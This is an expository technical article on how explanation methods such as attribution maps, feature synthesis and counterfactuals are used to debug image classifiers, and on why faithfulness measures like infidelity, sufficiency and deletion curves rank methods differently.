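# Evaluating debugging methods for image classifiers: faithful explanations and tests on out-of-class images

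## Image classifiers, their bugs and the explanations used to find them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "daisy" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. A network can do very well on its test pictures and still depend on the wrong thing, such as the grass under a cow. Debugging a classifier means finding and removing such dependences. Developers often do this using explanations: heat maps laid over a picture, synthesised images, altered photographs, or a few words on what some part of the network responds to. An explanation helps with debugging only if it is true of the network, which is hard to check.

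### From picture to label

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before according to its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer produces one number for each class, called the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed range. Most classifiers then turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of every logit and divides each exponential by their sum. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the softmax probability. The label is the class with the highest score, which is the same for both because the softmax keeps the classes in the same order.

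Because the probabilities must add up to 1, each class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes. Take a toy classifier with three classes and an image whose logits are 2 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for sheep, which gives a cow probability of 0.67. If a fence hides most of the animal and the cow logit drops to −1, the cow probability falls to 0.09 and the label becomes "horse". If the cow is instead in full view but wearing a saddle, and the cow logit stays at 2 while the horse logit rises to 4, the cow probability falls to 0.12 and the label is again "horse". The cow probability falls in the first case because there is less evidence for cow, and in the second because there is more evidence for horse. A developer who looks only at the cow probability will see little difference between the two cases, but the cow logit is −1 in the first and 2 in the second.

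The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three logits in the toy example were lower by ten, the cow probability would still be 0.67. A high probability therefore means that the class had a higher logit than the other classes on this image, but the network may still have found little evidence for it. A standard classifier also has no output for "none of these".

### Bugs

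Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes the model give wrong answers or learn associations that lead to errors. The contamination can be in the training data (wrong labels, or birds that always appear against blue sky), in the model (a coding mistake that resets some of the weights) or in the input at prediction time. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, distinguish the bug from its symptom. They use "failure" for a gap between what a model does and what it should do, and look for the bug among the failure's causes. A network can have a bug for a long time without visibly failing, because it gives right answers for a bad reason.

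The usual bad reason is a spurious feature, something that goes with a class in the training data without being part of it. Cows and grass are the everyday example. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach its five highest labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". (The service also gave "pasture" and "grass" 0.99 each in the first photograph, so its labels evidently do not compete as softmax classes do, and no rival class pushed the beach cow out.)

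A few photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and her co-authors also measured the effect of new surroundings, using pictures of wild animals from fixed, automatically triggered cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19 percent of the pictures from camera sites it had seen in training and 41 percent of those from new sites. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8 and 20 percent. That is a large improvement, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the background probably does not account for all of the lost accuracy, and lighting also differs between sites.

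Ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that test pictures often contain the same accidental correlations as the training pictures, so a network that exploits them keeps its high accuracy until somebody uses it elsewhere. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

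Newer models have the same weakness. Mohammad and Younis (*Shift-Reliance Alignment*, 2026) studied 40 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images and act as two-class classifiers when asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork?" They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. The models differed widely in how often the remaining scene misled them, and accuracy predicted this poorly. Across 18 models, the ranking by error on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false "yes" answers about objects the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15).

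### What each kind of explanation claims

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) calls an explanation local if it explains the model's decision on one input, and global if it explains how the model works as a whole.

An attribution map is local. It gives each pixel or region of one image a number for its influence on one class score, usually displayed as a heat map. The simplest version for deep networks is the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, so that the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit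 with respect to the pixels. For a colour image the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $I_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives.

A gradient map shows only that a tiny change to a bright pixel would move the logit more than an equally tiny change to a dark one. Because the map uses absolute values, a pixel that counts for the class looks the same as one that counts against it. The map also doesn't show how much each pixel contributes to the logit. In a linear classifier, a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the logit, but the map marks it brightly if its weight is large. Other attribution methods measure somewhat different things. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from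 a baseline image to the real one, while LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around the image and uses that model's weights. It is therefore not very surprising that the maps disagree. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, complain that the inventors of each method present it as the most faithful one, though the methods often produce entirely different maps for the same prediction.

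Feature synthesis constructs an image or patch that raises or lowers a chosen class score or some other quantity inside the network. Simonyan and his co-authors held the weights fixed, began with a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the logit, with a penalty on large pixel values. They chose the logit because an optimiser can also raise the softmax probability by suppressing the other classes, which produced poor pictures. The result concerns the network as a whole, and the method needs no photograph to start from. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) consider this its main advantage for debugging. They note that a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, will learn to associate forks with food classes, and that no attribution map can reveal this to a developer whose pictures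 contain no forks. But a synthesised image proves only that one pattern changes the score. Other patterns may change it too, and Casper and his co-authors warn that the part of the image a person recognises may not be the part that affects the network.

A third kind of explanation is verbal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input, such as one neuron or a weighted combination of several. Describing a unit as "pets" means that its activation is high on pictures of pets and low on everything else. This description covers every possible image, though the part about low activation is easy to forget. Concept methods also use words, but they start with a human idea, such as "stripes", and measure how strongly a class score depends on it.

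A counterfactual image is a photograph altered until the classifier changes its label. It is meant to show that the network would have answered differently had the picture differed in that respect. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as finding the smallest change that flips the label while keeping the picture realistic. If a classifier has labelled a man "blond", one counterfactual might darken his hair and another might give him a beard. The beard would point to a spurious feature. Bender and colleagues caution against taking "smallest" too literally, because image classifiers have many small local irregularities and a search for the least possible change may land on one of them. Such a change flips the label but tells the developer little about how the network behaves on other pictures.

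In practice, people combine these tools. Balayn and her co-authors gave 18 machine learning practitioners a debugging task on bird species and an interface with several kinds of explanation. In one example, a classifier recognises a woodpecker by the cactus it stands on. About two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs, generally using more than one kind of explanation. Some misread the explanations and settled on the wrong bug, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias.

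### Faithful and plausible explanations

Confirmation bias is a danger here because an explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They write about language models, but the same distinction applies to image classifiers.

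Jacovi and Goldberg also show that an explanation can help its users and still be false. For example, a heat map over a text could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the map looked sensible, and so would make better decisions. Yet every map would be false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

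Cohen, Chefer and Wolf report that their measure of faithfulness ranks attribution methods much as people do, and they count this in the measure's favour. The agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because people would prefer a tidy map of the object even if the network had ignored the object.

An image classifier can learn to rely on the background instead of the object. Adebayo and her colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97 percent of the time. For this network, an attribution map that highlights the sky and not the bird correctly shows the model's flaw. A map that traced the bird would please most viewers but hide the bug.

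Many image collections include object outlines drawn by people, and Cohen and her co-authors list agreement with such outlines among the common ways to evaluate explanations. This agreement is a reasonable measure of how well an attribution map locates an object, but not of how faithful the map is to the network. Simonyan and his co-authors used their maps to locate objects. They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and their entry in a localization contest had an error of 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent. Outlines can't test faithfulness because the object and the evidence the network uses coincide only if the network has no spurious features, and the developer is trying to find out whether it has any.

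### Accepted images, member images and unfamiliar images

A classifier accepts an image if it assigns the class in question to it, and rejects it otherwise. A member image is one that really shows the class, whether or not the classifier accepts it, and all other images are out-of-class. The cow on the beach is a member image that the classifier rejected. An empty meadow that the classifier labelled "cow" would be an accepted out-of-class image, and the same bug could produce both errors.

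Out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the training data, are not the same as out-of-class images. For the class "cow", an ordinary photograph of a horse is out-of-class, but it is not out-of-distribution if the network trained on thousands of horses. A cow photographed at night belongs to the class but is out-of-distribution for a network trained on daylight pictures. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses "covariate shift" for familiar classes under new conditions and "semantic shift" for new classes, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no class for it. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers in the field use "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, which would exclude the night-time cow.

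A classifier's rejection of an image is a poor sign that the image is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) stresses that training teaches a classifier only to tell its known classes apart. It may therefore assign low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous image and label a completely unfamiliar one with high confidence. The softmax makes this easy because some known class must get the highest score.

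### The missing answer key

A developer who owns a network can read every weight and intermediate value and run the network on any image. In a sense, the weights are a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, but they are useless as one because even a mid-sized classifier such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million of them. People want a short description, which leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation that loses information and must therefore be wrong on some inputs.

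There is no agreed short description to compare an explanation with. A person can check an image's label by looking at the image, but has nothing comparable to look at when checking the statement "this network recognises daisies by the vegetation behind them". *UNBOX* (2026), which introduces a method for describing a classifier in words without access to its training data or internal activations, reports that a classifier concentrated on background vegetation for "daisy" and on general outdoor-sports scenery for "baseball player". This diagnosis is believable and fits what others have found, but it rests on generated images, heat maps and word lists, which are themselves explanations whose faithfulness is in question.

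Researchers can deliberately plant a fault in a network to check whether an explanation identifies it, but this tests the explanation only on that fault. Otherwise, they have to test whether the network responds to certain images as it should if the explanation were true. Which images and responses should count is still an open question. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is not a sufficient criterion without specifying what the explanation claims and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. Their framework accepts either the logit or the probability as the score, but the two can give different results. In the case of the saddled cow, the probability fell sharply while the logit did not change.

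## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and why the measures disagree

The choice between logit and probability is one of several that a developer has to make before measuring faithfulness. In most of the many measures researchers have proposed, the evaluator alters the explained image or picks another one, runs the network on the result, and checks whether the output is what it should be if the explanation is true. The measures differ in which images the evaluator uses and which outcome counts as a success, so two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

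### Three measures based on altered images

Let $x$ be the image and $s(x)$ the network's score for the class it assigned to $x$. For altered versions of the image, $s$ is still the score for that class. Let $\phi$ be the numbers in an attribution map. Other explanations only name a set $R$ of regions. A developer can turn a map into such a set by keeping the few regions with the highest numbers.

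Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of a map as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(\Delta_I - \sum_j \phi_j I_j\right)^2\right], \qquad \Delta_I = s(x) - s(x - I)$$

Here $I$ is a change that the evaluator subtracts from the image, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$. The term $\Delta_I$ is the resulting drop in the class score. The sum is the drop that the map predicts, with each pixel's attribution $\phi_j$ multiplied by $I_j$, the amount subtracted from that pixel. If a map gives one pixel the value 2 and all others 0, and the change lowers that pixel by 0.5, the predicted drop is 1. If the score falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.36. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors, so a low value means that the map predicts well how the score responds to changes.

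The evaluator chooses the changes, and Yeh and his co-authors prove that this choice determines which map is best. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, the best map is the gradient. For changes that set one pixel at a time to zero, it amounts to occlusion, the drop in score when that pixel is blanked out. For changes that blank out random sets of pixels with a particular weighting, it amounts to the Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. The experiments were consistent with this. On ImageNet photographs with square patches removed, the map optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for the gradient. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, had the lowest infidelity under the Shapley weighting.

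Ranking methods by infidelity therefore partly measures how well each method's assumptions match the evaluator's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution map depends on such assumptions, for example about what counts as a missing feature, and can be interpreted only relative to them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

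Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set of regions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced them for text, where the explanation is a set of words:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ contains only the cited evidence, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. A low SUFF is good because it means the cited evidence alone keeps the score up, and a high COMP is good because it means the score falls without that evidence. Deletion curves extend comprehensiveness by removing more and more of the image. DeYoung and his co-authors use the probability of the predicted class as the score. They say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

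SUFF and COMP are useful for comparing explanations only when the explanations are the same size. An explanation that cites the whole picture has a perfect SUFF of 0, and its COMP is the entire drop in the classifier's score from the full picture to a blank one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes the same weakness in Average Drop, a measure similar to sufficiency that multiplies the image by the explanation map. A map with the value 1 everywhere can get the best possible result.

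### Opposite rankings without any error

Suppose a photograph has three regions: an animal (a), grass (b) and a barn (c). The cow score is 1 for the whole picture, 1 for the animal alone, and 1 for the grass and barn together. It is 0 for the grass alone and 0 for the animal and barn without grass. A network could produce these scores if it associates a barn on grass with a farm that has cows, and a barn without grass with a stable that has horses.

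One explanation cites the animal and another cites the grass. For the animal, SUFF is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value, and COMP is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is poor. For the grass, SUFF is 1 − 0 = 1, which is poor, and COMP is 1 − 0 = 1, the best possible value. So the animal scores better on sufficiency and the grass scores better on comprehensiveness. Both explanations are true in a sense, because the animal would be enough by itself to produce the network's output, but in this particular picture removing the grass changes the output and removing the animal does not.

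Adding the barn to the animal lowers the score from 1 to 0 in this example, which may look contrived. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the measures can disagree even if adding a region never lowers the score. In their example, the complete input has four regions and a score of 20, and removing one region lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the region. They compare three maps, taking the two highest-ranked regions of each as its cited evidence, and compute infidelity by removing one region at a time.

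| Values for regions 1 to 4 | Cited regions | Infidelity (low is good) | SUFF (low is good) | COMP (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores better on one measure. The top map gives the exact effect of removing any single region. But it does badly on sufficiency because region 1 matters only in combination with others, so regions 1 and 2 score only 1 point by themselves. The bottom map has high comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing regions 3 and 4 leaves only regions 1 and 2 and their 1 point.

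### Measures based on other images

An evaluator can also test an explanation without altering the image, by checking how the network treats other images. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) do this in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. In one of their examples, a classifier assigns landscapes to biomes, and the explanation for labelling one photograph "savannah" is that it contains a zebra. If that is the reason, the classifier should give other photographs with zebras the same label.

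They turn this into two probabilities. Write $f(x)$ for the label of an image, $e(x)$ for its explanation, and $\mu$ for the distribution from which the evaluator draws a second image $x'$:

$$m^{c}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\right)$$

$$m^{s}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ holds for } x'\right)$$

The first measure is consistency, the share of images with the same explanation that also get the same label. Dasgupta and his co-authors call the second sufficiency, but it differs from DeYoung's measure of the same name. It covers all images that contain a zebra, including any whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree", with nothing removed from them.

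Both probabilities depend on $\mu$. Suppose the network labels 98 of 100 zebra photographs from safaris "savannah", but only 60 of 100 from zoos. Then $m^{s}$ for the same explanation of the same photograph is 0.98 or 0.60, depending on where the other photographs come from. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. They also tested the effect of changing the population on census records, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split the records randomly into two populations, one with about three-quarters of the high earners and the other with about three-quarters of everybody else, and measured the consistency of the same four explanation methods on the same model in both. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, scored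 highest in one population (0.93), and SHAP scored highest in the other (0.89).

If $\mu$ is chosen so that the evaluator samples only images that the network labelled "savannah", then $f(x') = f(x)$ for every one of them, and any explanation of that label scores a perfect 1, even "contains some pixels". If nine-tenths of the sample carries the label, this empty explanation still scores 0.9. A high score therefore means little unless the sample contains plenty of images that the network labelled differently, or the evaluator reports what an empty explanation would have scored.

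No two photographs are likely to produce exactly the same heat map, so there are no matching maps to compare when estimating consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to determine consistency in such cases, because two explanation methods can agree on every image the evaluator looks at even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. SHAP's consistency is perfect by construction, since its numbers add up to the model's output (apart from a constant) and identical numbers therefore imply identical outputs. Yet on six datasets the estimates were 0.03 or lower, because the numbers hardly ever repeated. Rounding them to one decimal place raised the estimate for the census records from 0.02 to 0.95. An evaluator of heat maps would likewise have to group similar maps, and the result would depend on the grouping.

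### Are the measures incomplete or just bad?

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why measures disagree. They describe a measure by three components: the comparisons, which are the inputs on which the evaluator scores the network; an assessment rule, which turns the original score and the new one into a mark for the explanation; and an aggregation rule, which combines the marks. In symbols,

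$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

where $\omega$ is one comparison drawn from the distribution $\nu$, $\ell$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule, usually the mean. For infidelity, the comparisons are the randomly changed images and the mark is the squared error with a minus sign. For comprehensiveness there is one comparison, the image without the cited regions, and the mark is the drop in score. Another measure, the prediction gap on important features, also disturbs the highest-ranked features but ignores the direction of the change. It gives credit for finding a region that holds the score down, whereas comprehensiveness gives a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each kept its original rankings.

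On their account, the word "faithful" does not specify the three components. It requires an explanation to be accurate, but a highlighted region could mean either that the score depends on the region or that the region is enough to support the score. These are different facts about the network, and the explanation's purpose has to determine which is meant.

The measures may instead disagree because they are unreliable, and there is evidence for this too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) uses reliability tests from psychology. It treats each image as a rater of attribution methods and checks how far the raters agree, and whether different measures give similar results for the same method. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of these tests, because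 a measure cannot be valid unless it is reliable.

Noise can't fully explain why the measures disagree, however. In the four-region example, every score is known exactly, so averaging would not make the three rankings agree. Disagreement between images isn't necessarily noise either, since an attribution method may be more faithful on some images than on others.

Some of the disagreement is probably error. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) abandons Average Drop and a companion measure because earlier researchers had found a flaw in both, and it warns that altered images are inputs the model has never seen. If a score falls because of the grey hole in a picture rather than what the hole covers, the evaluator has made a mistake that no purpose would justify. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may be a matter of purpose in one setting and a source of error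 in another.

Their case against the rival view that researchers hold conflicting ideas of faithfulness seems weaker. They point out that all the measures they rewrote assess an explanation by the network's scores on chosen inputs, but their framework admits only measures of that type. It excludes from the start the conflicting idea that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation.

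Their example of why an explanation's purpose matters comes from credit. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values. These values divide the blame fairly but can give applicants poor advice on what to correct. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points evenly, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons.

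Testing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. The same could happen with an X-ray classifier that recognises a hospital by either of two marks on the film. Removing only one mark would leave the score unchanged, so an evaluator who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither.

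### Which comparisons a debugger needs

An attribution map that highlights the grass in a photograph of a cow can be read in more than one way. It could mean that this photograph would score lower without the grass, which a developer can test by removing the grass and scoring the photograph again. It could also mean that the network accepts grass as a cow, which has to be tested on an image of grass without a cow, an out-of-class image. A developer who wants to repair the network usually needs the second, broader claim, because the repair must work on images that nobody has looked at yet.

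For most debugging, then, the comparisons should include out-of-class images. A network that labels empty meadows "cow" makes that error only on such images, so a sample of accepted cow photographs can't reveal it, and every explanation would look perfect on that sample by Dasgupta's measures. The sufficiency test produces an out-of-class image of sorts when the evaluator keeps the grass and deletes the cow, but the deletion leaves a hole, so the image is probably also out-of-distribution. An ordinary photograph of a meadow has no hole, though it differs from the original in many other ways.

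Rejected images need a different score. Usually $s$ is the score of the class that the network predicted. If the network labels a photo of a cow on a beach as "beach", the measures would test an explanation of "beach", while the developer wants to know why the network didn't predict "cow". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the choice between the predicted and the true class among the decisions that affect results, along with the size of the altered pieces and what replaces them. Using the cow score also changes what counts as a good result. That score is already low, so removing the cited region can hardly lower it much further. If the explanation is that the sand keeps the score down, removing the sand should raise it.

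The aggregation rule matters because bugs are often rare. Suppose a collection has 990 cows on grass, which the network labels correctly, and 10 on beaches, which it mislabels. The explanation "has the shape of a cow" holds for all 1,000, so Dasgupta's sufficiency is 0.99 for any correctly labelled photograph. The developer is looking for the ten failures, but they lower the average by only 0.01. If sufficiency were calculated separately for each background, it would be 1 for grass and 0 for beaches.

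Yeh and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied on the animal and another on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from attribution maps which half a network used. They were right 88 percent of the time with the map that minimised infidelity for blanking out one half or the other, but only 47 to 53 percent of the time, about chance, with three other kinds of map. The successful map was built from the same comparison that people had to judge, so the result supports choosing comparisons to suit the task more than it supports infidelity in general.

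### Other criteria for comparing methods

Developers also choose between methods for reasons other than faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose measures researchers can compute without human participants. It sorts the proposals into 41 groups and assigns these to seven criteria. Faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, is the most common criterion, with 18 groups devoted to it directly. The others are plausibility, simplicity, coverage, efficiency, and two kinds of stability: whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and whether repeated runs on one input give the same explanation. (It calls the second kind "consistency", a word Dasgupta and his co-authors use differently.) The review puts faithfulness first because, without that requirement, an explanation could be arbitrary. It does not test when the measures agree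 or conflict in practice.

Stability across similar inputs can conflict with faithfulness. Yeh and his co-authors measure instability as the largest change in the map within a small distance $r$ of the image:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \left\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\right\|$$

A method that returns the same map for every image has a perfect instability score of 0 but explains nothing. A network may also respond very differently to two nearly identical images, in which case a faithful map has to change between them. But moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient maps over slightly noisy copies of handwritten digits, instability fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, instability roughly halved, while infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Stability over repeated runs conflicts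 less with faithfulness, but it is weak evidence of it, since a method can repeat the same mistake every time.

Simplicity conflicts with faithfulness more directly. If a network draws on ten regions, an explanation that cites two leaves out eight. Sometimes the omission is harmless, as with the marsupials in North America, but it is risky for a debugger because a spurious feature with a modest effect could easily be left out.

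Coverage is the share of inputs or outputs for which a method provides any explanation. Attribution methods have full coverage because they return a map for any image they receive. A method that returned nothing when its explanation failed a test would have lower coverage, but the explanations it did give would probably be more faithful. Faithfulness also conflicts with limits on computing time. Exact Shapley values require the network's scores for every possible set of features, which Yeh and colleagues call infeasible for large images, so developers use estimates. More computing time reduces this conflict, but not the one between faithfulness and simplicity.

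Plausibility conflicts with faithfulness whenever the network relies on a spurious feature. Yet in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the group of measures with the most publications (119) compares explanations with a supposed correct answer. Many of these answers are human annotations, and comparing explanations with them tends to reward plausibility.

Usefulness is not among the seven criteria, because measuring it takes experiments with people. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map, or faithful without being useful, like the list of a network's weights.

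## Testing an explanation by removing parts of the image

The usual way to measure the faithfulness of an attribution map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how fast the class score falls. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test only one set of regions, so they compare explanations fairly only when the explanations are the same size. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this problem by removing or adding pixels in steps until they have covered the whole image.

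### Deletion and insertion curves

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, set out the procedure, which they credit to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). The evaluator sorts the $N$ pixels of an image from the highest attribution to the lowest and picks a blank reference image, which may be black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. For deletion, the evaluator replaces the top pixel with its counterpart from the reference image, then the top two, and so on, recording the class probability each time. For insertion, the evaluator starts from the reference image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The two results are averages:

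$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s\left(x^{\setminus k}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s\left(x^{k}\right)$$

Here $x^{\setminus k}$ is the photograph without its top $k$ pixels, and $x^{k}$ is the reference image with only those $k$ pixels restored. Each average is the area under a curve that plots the score against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

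Suppose a photograph of a cow has four regions, and a map ranks them in the order head, body, grass, sky. The cow probability is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the blank image.

| Regions changed | Deletion | Insertion | Removal, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The deletion area is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.225, and the insertion area is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.8. A map with the opposite ranking would do worse on both, with a deletion area of 0.6 and an insertion area of 0.425.

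Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first, an order often abbreviated as MoRF. The last column shows the opposite order, which removes the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), and the score should stay high for as long as possible. This column matches the insertion column read from bottom to top, because removing the sky and the grass leaves the same picture as restoring the head and the body. Insertion and LeRF removal are therefore the same test when they use the same fill.

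Both areas depend only on the order of the pixels. A map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with 100, 3, 2 and 1, although the second gives the top region far more weight. Schinagl and his co-authors took advantage of this by replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation and training a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas. A good area is weaker evidence of faithfulness for such a map, because the network was trained to achieve it. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, warn that an optimiser can find adversarial masks, which lower the score by disrupting the network without necessarily explaining its decisions. Schinagl and his co-authors took precautions against shortcuts of this kind, such as ranking whole regions during training and varying their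 size.

### Damage from the removal itself

If removing part of a photograph lowers the classifier's score, the cause may be the missing evidence or the hole itself, which makes the photograph out-of-distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

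Deletion curves usually plot the softmax probability, which can also fall because a pattern of grey squares resembles another class, such as a crossword puzzle.

An evaluator who removes pixels from an image has to put something in their place, and the substitute may bias the diagnosis. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this problem missingness bias in their paper *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They suggested avoiding it by using vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a list, so the evaluator can leave a patch off the list instead of painting over it. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 need the full grid of pixels.

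Transformers also tolerate painted-over patches better than convolutional networks do. Jiang et al. cite an earlier experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet picture. The transformer DeiT-S kept 70 percent accuracy, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1 percent. Even a random map will produce a steep deletion curve on a network that sensitive to missing patches.

### Other ways to fill the hole

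The simplest repair is to fill the removed pixels differently, but the choice of fill can change which method scores best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed the most relevant pixels first. The gradient multiplied by the pixel values scored best when they filled in the average colour, and SHAP scored best when they used random colours. They point out that replacing an edge with the average colour only changes its contrast, so the network can still detect it. Random colours destroy the edge, but they also make the picture look less like a photograph.

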